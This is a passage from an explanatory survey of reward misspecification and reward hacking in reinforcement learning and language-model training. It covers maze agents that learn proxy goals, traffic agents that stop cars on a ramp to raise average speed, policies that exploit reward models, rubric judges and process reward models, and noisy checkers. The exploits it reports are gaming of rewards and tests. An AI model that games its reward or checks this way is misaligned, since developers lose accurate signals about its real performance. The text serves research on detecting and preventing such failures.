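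Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best achievable. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, this mouse is one of the possible results. If every level then has the cheese away from the corner, the mouse can lose nearly all its reward. The general theorem applies whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the optimum. It proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

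The paper's alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, which is the policy's regret on the level where it is largest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1 on a maze with the cheese away from the corner, however rare such mazes are. A policy whose regret is at most 0.01 on every level has to go to the cheese almost everywhere. The second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best achievable under any mix of the levels. The proof relies on the policy being able to see which level it is in, so that a single policy can be optimal on all of them and the minimum worst-case regret is zero.

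Maximising the worst-case *reward* would not give the same protection. If the cheese in some maze is walled off, every policy scores 0 there, so the worst-case reward is 0 however well the mouse does in other mazes. Regret in that maze is also 0, because no policy could have done better. The worst-case regret therefore comes from a maze where improvement is possible.

In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret and adds them to training. Once the mouse has learned to go to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have the highest regret. The adversary keeps selecting these mazes, so the mouse trains on far more of them than it would meet by chance.

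Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based training with ordinary training in three grid worlds, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% to succeed in the corner maze and in a game of keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit levels, succeeded in all three environments even at 0.001% if it was given the best achievable reward on each level.

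Outside a toy environment, an adversary has to estimate that figure. A common estimate is the highest reward earned on the level so far. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Chests were scarce on the distinguishing levels, so agents seldom earned a high reward there by chance. The estimated regret on those levels was therefore too low, and the adversary chose other levels.

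Even when informative levels are common, an agent may learn the proxy goal first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the corner region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went directly to the cheese. Regret fell abruptly at each change, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. The paper's theory, which describes an idealised learner, predicts this progression from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Stopping training in the middle stage would leave an agent that went to the corner, even though the reward was correct throughout.

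These methods all depend on the reward being right on the rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an assumption. If the reward were wrong there and exploiting the error earned more reward than playing as intended, a policy that played as intended would appear to have high regret. The adversary would then select those levels and train the policy to exploit the error. A method that corrects a misleading pattern in the levels could make a local fault in the reward more harmful.

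### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied rewards that were wrong. They used simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river. For each, they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty proxies, trained agents only on a proxy, and measured both rewards.

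They sorted the faults into three kinds. In a misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives one too much or too little weight. In an ontological error, it measures a different quantity from the one that matters, such as average speed instead of journey time. In a scope error, it measures too little of the environment. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. A scope error most resembles a test suite that checks only some functions, because the proxy can be accurate wherever it measures but contain no information about the rest.

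The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
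| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

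Four of the nine faults did no harm in this comparison. With the penalty for shooting in Riverraid, larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned more points in the real game. However, some agents found a bug in that simulator that kept the plane still at the start of the level while time passed, so they survived without shooting or playing.

### How a stationary car raises the average speed

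In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp try to merge into highway traffic. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy controls a few. The designers want short journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. This seems a fair substitute because journeys take less time when traffic moves faster.

A car that joins the highway makes the cars behind it slow down a little. Agents with small networks merged anyway, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, and because it greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose. But the stopped cars never reached their destinations, so the average commute became much longer.

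In an invented example of how the two measures diverge, twenty cars are driving along a kilometre of highway and one car is waiting to join.

| | The car merges | The car is still waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average journey time | 50 s | at least 67 s |

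One stationary car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount, because speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time can grow without limit. The two measures roughly agree as long as every car keeps moving, and disagree seriously only when a car is stationary. The policy can create this situation at any time, so an error that would be rare in ordinary traffic becomes part of its normal behaviour.

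### Sudden drops as networks grow

In the merging example, once the network passed a certain size, the proxy reward rose sharply while the true reward fell, and the agents began to stop on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition and found four among the nine proxies. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen acceptable driving and no trend that predicted the drop.

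The harm was less obvious in the epidemic simulator, where the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the unpopularity of restrictions imposed without an obvious emergency. The version that Liu and colleagues later used gives political cost the same weight as infections, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the experimenters' choice of weight.

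Pan and colleagues tested the effect of training time only in Riverraid, with the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, but true reward fell with further training. This proxy was one of the four that had seemed harmless when only network size varied. They also gave the traffic agents finer control over acceleration, which left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More accurate infection data in the epidemic simulator had a similar but weaker effect.

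More training does not always move an agent away from the intended behaviour. In Elliott and colleagues' maze, it ended the corner-seeking stage, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly more reliable in the maze with the dish. In both cases, the reward on the informative levels was correct. In Riverraid, where the reward was wrong, further training increased the harm.

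Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They took a small network with acceptable behaviour as a trusted policy and measured how differently another policy would act in the same situations. For the merging example, two detectors based on the average difference ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A third, based on how much the difference varied during a run, scored 71%. In the epidemic simulator, the same three detectors scored between 45% and 88%. No detector did well on every task, and the test sets were small, with 23 policies for the merging example and 13 for the epidemic.

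### What later work confirmed and changed

These networks were tiny by current standards. The trusted policy in the merging example had a single hidden layer of four units. The exact sizes at which behaviour changed are therefore weak evidence about modern systems, and researchers now also study the problem in language models trained on planted loopholes. The simulators are still used to test possible remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses them to test a way of correcting a faulty reward with preference judgements, and describes the same traffic exploit, in which the controlled cars block the ramp so that others can't merge. It simulates these judgements because collecting enough from experts would cost too much.

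*Correlated Proxies* found the same kind of harm in the traffic and epidemic simulators as in the diabetes simulator. It also clarified why the traffic proxy had looked reasonable. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward in the merging example, using the behaviour of their own agents. *Correlated Proxies* measured the correlation on a policy that drives like a person and found that it was clearly positive. Because the sign depends on whose driving is measured, a designer who checks the proxy against ordinary traffic can reasonably approve it.

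The later papers also swapped the true and proxy rewards in the diabetes example. In Pan and colleagues' 2022 version, the true reward was the cost of treatment and the proxy was the patient's health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure from the point of view of a patient short of money. *Correlated Proxies* and Liu and colleagues treat health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, so the same careful, expensive treatment is much closer to what would score well on their true reward.

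## Reward models that lose accuracy as training moves away from their data

The faulty rewards in the traffic and epidemic simulators were formulas, and their errors did not change with the agents' behaviour. No formula exists for most of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation of a contract, so developers use a reward model as the proxy. Its errors depend on which answers were in its training data, and optimisation changes the answers it scores.

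### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

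The comparisons cover only a limited range of answers, usually from the policy before optimisation, and the network extrapolates to all others. Suppose the answers in the data run from 50 to 200 words, and the longer one usually wins because it is more complete. A score that rises with length fits these comparisons well, and nothing in the data corrects it for an answer of 2,000 words. A policy trained on this score gets a higher reward for every added paragraph, and soon its answers are longer than any in the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as their example of such an error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

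Random noise in the scores would do less damage. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises in proportion to the proxy reward, with slope

*variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)*

If the two variances are equal, true reward rises half as much as proxy reward, so the policy never gets worse. True reward can fall only if the noise is of a different kind, or if the errors grow as the answers become less familiar.

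### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring such a fall precisely takes more human labels than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results.

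Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts did not always follow this pattern. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures only the gap between the two models, not any gap between the gold model and people.

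### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

*best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)*

Roughly, α reflects how quickly true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's growing errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted well. They chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

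The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 147 samples. Doubling β to 0.5 moves the peak to d = 1, or about 6 samples, and halves the gain.

| Samples (about) | d | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
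| 15 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.50 |

If the proxy is equally unreliable on every task, the same number of samples is best for all of them. If half the tasks have β = 0.25 and half have β = 0.5, the best single choice is about 15 samples. The average gain is then 0.67, slightly below the 0.75 possible if the designer could choose separately for each half. But a designer who tuned the number only on the more reliable tasks, where β = 0.25, would choose 147 and gain nothing on the others.

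For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7 and the gain is 1.36. The coefficients are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement. With best-of-n, KL divergence grows only roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against d, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

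### What moved the curves

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference, while one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

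Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Size mattered less than in Pan and colleagues' simulators, where larger networks suddenly began to exploit the reward. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A sudden change remains possible at sizes Gao and colleagues did not test.

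They also tried subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The finding is compatible with the large benefit from a KL penalty in *Correlated Proxies*, because stopping early also avoids most of the fall in true reward.

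A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model's data include the policy's current answers. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting the total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gain. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the original 1.36. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their curve but did not test it, and they expect the curve to fail once the rounds become too short.

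### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and their coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. Gao and colleagues also found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one. In it, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

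Their theory gives every possible answer an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain then has two separate limits:

*gain ≤ σ√(2K)*  and  *gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))*

The first limit comes from selection. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and always choosing it takes a KL divergence of about log N. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to the prompt, the policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM answers, because the data contain no information about any others.

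Suppose p is 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, and a KL budget above about 7.6 cannot raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5σ and the largest useful KL budget is about 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 14%.

The theory explains why gains level off, but not why true reward falls. The proxy in the proof gives an average score to every answer missing from the data, so optimising it harder does not push the policy towards those answers. True reward falls when a reward model scores some unfamiliar answers too highly.

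Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach on 128 new prompts. A curve in √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them. Curves in M or √M fitted much worse. Plain log M fitted almost as well as √log M, and for the smallest proxy the two were indistinguishable.

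The experimenters increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the benefit may come from more varied prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. They only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to give answers that would not appear even among their 8,192 samples per prompt, so the formula is an uncertain guide to how long to train.

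### When selection has a single best strength

A designer who can measure true reward on some answers can look for the number of samples at which true reward peaks. This search is simple if there is only one peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem to the effect that there is only one for best-of-n and similar methods.

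An answer's rank is the share of the starting policy's answers that have a lower proxy reward. Best-of-n returns an answer of rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so a larger n shifts weight toward higher ranks. Suppose the true reward rises with rank up to some point and then falls. It then crosses any level c at most twice, first upward and then downward. Averaging with these weights can remove crossings but cannot add any, so as n grows the expected true reward also crosses c at most twice, in the same order. The expected true reward therefore has at most one peak, because two separate peaks would break this rule at some level.

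The condition that true reward has a single peak by rank is necessary to this argument. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are worth 1 at ranks 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.98 to 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. Expected true reward is then 0.32 with one sample, 0.44 with three, 0.27 with 12, 0.77 with 100 and 0.37 with 1,000. A designer who stopped at the first fall would miss the much higher second peak. (The published proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n.)

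A proxy that is reliable only on some tasks could produce such a pattern. Good answers might have middling proxy scores on some tasks and near-top scores on others. If n is the same for all tasks, the condition has to hold for the true reward averaged over tasks at each rank.

Where it does hold, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm can find the peak from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. They also use a soft version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with higher probabilities for higher proxy scores. In one test, they made the proxy wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Both methods need some true rewards for tuning, which a designer might get from a judge too expensive for routine use.

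### A peak at step 240

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded the rise and fall during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train an open model with 8 billion parameters on medical prompts. Their proxy was a prompted judge, GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The proxy's errors therefore did not come from fitting a reward model to comparisons. The gold score came from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much to run.

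A response can easily satisfy some of the criteria without being a good answer. For example, the rubric for a question about elbow injuries in children gives credit if the exact phrase "ligament laxity" appears. A prompt has the same rubric each time it comes up, and general criteria such as clear language appear in many rubrics, so a habit that satisfies a criterion earns reward repeatedly.

Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy on 1,000 medical prompts from another source, using criteria written by physicians. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell by more than 20 points between its peak and step 600.

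| Score (%) | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score on new prompts | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Average gold score on new prompts, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| The same, with half the criteria dropped in training | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| Average proxy score on training prompts, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 94.8 |

The gold judge scored only the new prompts, so it is unknown whether quality also fell on the training prompts, where the proxy score was close to its maximum. The policy's habits may have done more harm on the new prompts, or the same harm on both sets. Late in training, the science answers all ran to the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

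The gold judge can also be wrong. A constant bias would not make its scores fall while the proxy's rose, but a bias that changed with the policy's style could. At step 600, the proxy accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of the medical criteria. The reverse happened for 2.5%, so nearly all the disagreements favoured the policy.

The remedy the paper is named after removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. An answer that depends on one trick then earns reward for it only some of the time, while a broadly good answer scores well whichever criteria remain. Similar criteria weaken the effect. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, independently dropping each criterion half the time removes all three only one time in eight. Grouping such criteria and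 dropping them together raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout reduced the fall but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated ordinary dropout in only one setting, a smaller model on the medical prompts. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and training without dropout gave 23.2. The larger model's medical improvement of about 2 points is smaller than the difference between those two runs. The 7-point improvement in science is stronger evidence that dropout helps.

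### Scoring every step of the reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This should make it harder to earn reward for a lucky guess, but it also gives the policy many more scores to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using a process reward model as the only source of reward. The policies reached scores above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. The researchers estimate that 43% of the gain in reward came from style.

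The policy exploited the two reward models differently. With Skywork, it learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning, while with the Qwen model it avoided mistakes by writing very little of substance. The Qwen model was trained to find the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues score each solution by its lowest-scoring step. An extra step can therefore lower the reward but never raise it, which favours short solutions with nothing to mark wrong. The policy was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and solved so few of the problems that it could earn little reward from correct work instead.

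Style had seemed less of a problem in tests on fixed solutions, where rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved both reward models' scores by less than 0.1. But the Qwen model also kept giving high scores to solutions paired with an unrelated question. A reward model can therefore be insensitive to small changes in wording and still reward a policy for text that only resembles mathematics.

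### Why accuracy is a weak guide, and why some errors help

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation. But ranking accuracy gives every wrong ranking the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the harm from a wrong ranking depends on how likely the policy is to give the answers being ranked. Measures that account for this likelihood usually predicted the results of training better than ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still only weakly.

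In the simplest case of their theory, training changes the score that a policy assigns to an answer at the rate

*probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)*

Suppose a policy gives a worthless answer 50% of the time, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 49% of the time, and an excellent answer worth 1 the remaining 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.255. The push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.49 × 0.245 ≈ 0.12 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.745 ≈ 0.007 for the excellent one. The mediocre answer gets 16 times the push because it is more common. It soon takes over, and Shang and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on how long the policy can remain stuck on it.

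Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0. The average reward drops to 0.01, and training makes only the excellent answer more likely. The error makes the proxy less accurate but helps the policy learn the excellent answer sooner. For the same reason, giving partial credit can slow learning when the policy produces partly right answers much more often than fully right ones. The theory assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact updates, but Shang and colleagues also report supporting experiments with language models.

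Other reward errors make little difference. An answer whose mistaken reward is still below the policy's average generally gains no probability. A mistaken reward also has little effect on an answer that the starting policy almost never gives, because training changes an answer's probability in proportion to its current probability. However, this second guarantee covers only a fixed length of training. The starting probability at which it holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so an overrated answer that does no harm in a short run can still end up with most of the probability in a long one.

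## Checkers that err on every task: random noise and errors a policy can learn

Reward models give graded scores, but for mathematics and code, developers often use a checker instead, which gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. The checker may compare the answer with a key, run a test suite or use a language model to judge the answer. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although some of the verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi concluded from their survey that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a policy can trigger may halt or undo it.

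### How random errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers

A checker with random errors gives every right answer the same chance of acceptance, 1 minus the false negative rate, and every wrong answer a chance equal to the false positive rate. Youden's index, written J, is therefore:

*J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate*

On average, a right answer therefore receives J more reward than a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the reward that right and wrong answers share and leaves the clean signal multiplied by J. As long as J is positive, training still moves the policy towards right answers, but more weakly.

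Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The table is based on these error rates, assuming that the errors are random and that the policy is right half the time.

| | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negative rate | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong ones | 1.80 | 1.02 |

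The last figure equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, and would be 2.00 with a perfect checker. The judge's push is only about half as strong as a perfect checker's, but it still favours right answers.

### Training with J above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues worked out what this implies for a whole training run in *Rate or Fate?*. Their theory follows p, the share of a policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong. In its simplest form, p falls at the rate

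*step size × (J / standard deviation of rewards) × p²(1 − p)²*

Learning is slow when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right, because the last factor is then close to zero. Only the sign of J determines whether p falls or rises. If J is positive and the policy sometimes gives a right answer, p eventually falls to zero however noisy the checker is, though with J = 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If J is zero, p stays where it is on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

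Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program it wrote against the problem's tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random, with a new draw for every response. Training lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes over the problems, without a KL penalty. Each accuracy below is an average of five runs on 594 other problems. The starting policy solved 12.8% of them.

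| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. A J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all the policy's ability, which is a large effect for so weak a signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the answers may have grown longer as they got worse. Answers over the length limit automatically scored 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

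The two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results, and the standard deviation of the rewards may explain why. With a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, the checker without false positives accepts under 4% of answers, while the checker without false negatives accepts 74%. GRPO gives a rare success a larger advantage than a common one. If every problem were equally hard, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers would be about 0.75 with the first checker and 0.60 with the second, for groups of eight. The order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time. False positives are therefore more costly on problems that a policy mostly fails, and false negatives on problems that it mostly solves. (*Rate or Fate?* cites its formula for late training in support of the experimental result, but late in training the formula favours the checker without false negatives.)

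### Why random errors can still lower the final accuracy

The theoretical result that noise affects only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training. After 1,410 steps, accuracy was still lower at every lower value of J, so a developer with a fixed training budget ends up with a worse model when the checker is noisier. The experiment supports the predicted direction, but it was too short to show whether the noisy runs would ever catch up.

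With a KL penalty, longer training may not close the gap either. The policy settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting policy balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens that push, so the policy settles closer to where it started. Suppose the starting policy is right 20% of the time and the penalty has a tenth of the weight of the reward term. In the theory's equation, accuracy then settles at about 87% with a perfect checker, but about 69% with a checker that makes each kind of error 25% of the time.

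*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) measured losses under such conditions, using a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending strongly on the model. Training also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change a response's probability. Adding it back in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training set-up.

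The same paper proposes a correction for cases where a developer can estimate how often the checker errs in each direction. The training algorithm uses these estimates to rescale the signal so that it matches the clean signal on average. The rescaling has to come after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting a constant from all rewards, or dividing them all by a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. With real reward models, *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of it against errors that a policy can exploit.

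### Flipping one verdict or a whole group of them

Random errors can affect each response separately or all responses to a question at once. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with four responses per question.

With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 50% of questions, J is zero, and training failed.

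Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together because they expected flipping them individually to be too mild a test. Plesner and colleagues found in 2026 that individual flips did more harm, in unit-test experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

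GRPO's formula suggests why reversing a checker's verdicts on a whole group of answers can do less harm than reversing verdicts one at a time. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. If the checker reverses the whole group, all eight score 1 and every advantage is zero. If it reverses each verdict separately with a 10% chance, it accepts at least one wrong answer 57% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65, although it is no better than the other seven. In a group with both right and wrong answers, reversing every verdict does harm because it reverses every advantage, but the groups with correct verdicts outweigh the reversed ones as long as fewer than half are reversed.

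Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, not with the group's mean. If the rewards for a group of eight wrong answers were reversed, all eight would therefore push the policy in the same misleading direction, while separate errors would partly cancel. Their expectation may have been right for their own method.

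The experiments also differ in whether the same errors return when a question comes up again. In *Rate or Fate?* they did not, because the experimenters drew new errors for every response. A wrong answer that was rewarded on the first pass was no more likely to be rewarded on the second than any other wrong answer. In the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot, few, if any, questions would have come up twice, because at 128 questions a step, training covered only about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems. Gupta and Joshi do not report whether the flips used by Plesner and colleagues stayed the same when a question was repeated.

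A policy can memorise persistent errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used fixed, wrong answer keys for selected prompts. Llama models reached high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests memorisation. Qwen models still improved on new problems with almost all the keys wrong.

### How much of the tolerance comes from the model

J doesn't explain that difference between Qwen and Llama. It also doesn't explain why, as Gupta and Joshi report, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. J was 0.4 there, which predicts only slower learning. The model also did poorly with clean rewards.

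Lv and colleagues give evidence that Qwen already had most of the ability that training seemed to add. They replaced the checker with a reward for phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as "First I need to", regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 70.21%, less than 2 points below the result with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. The high score with noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that a policy can learn something new from a noisy checker. The direction of the reward still mattered, since training failed when rewards were flipped on half the questions.

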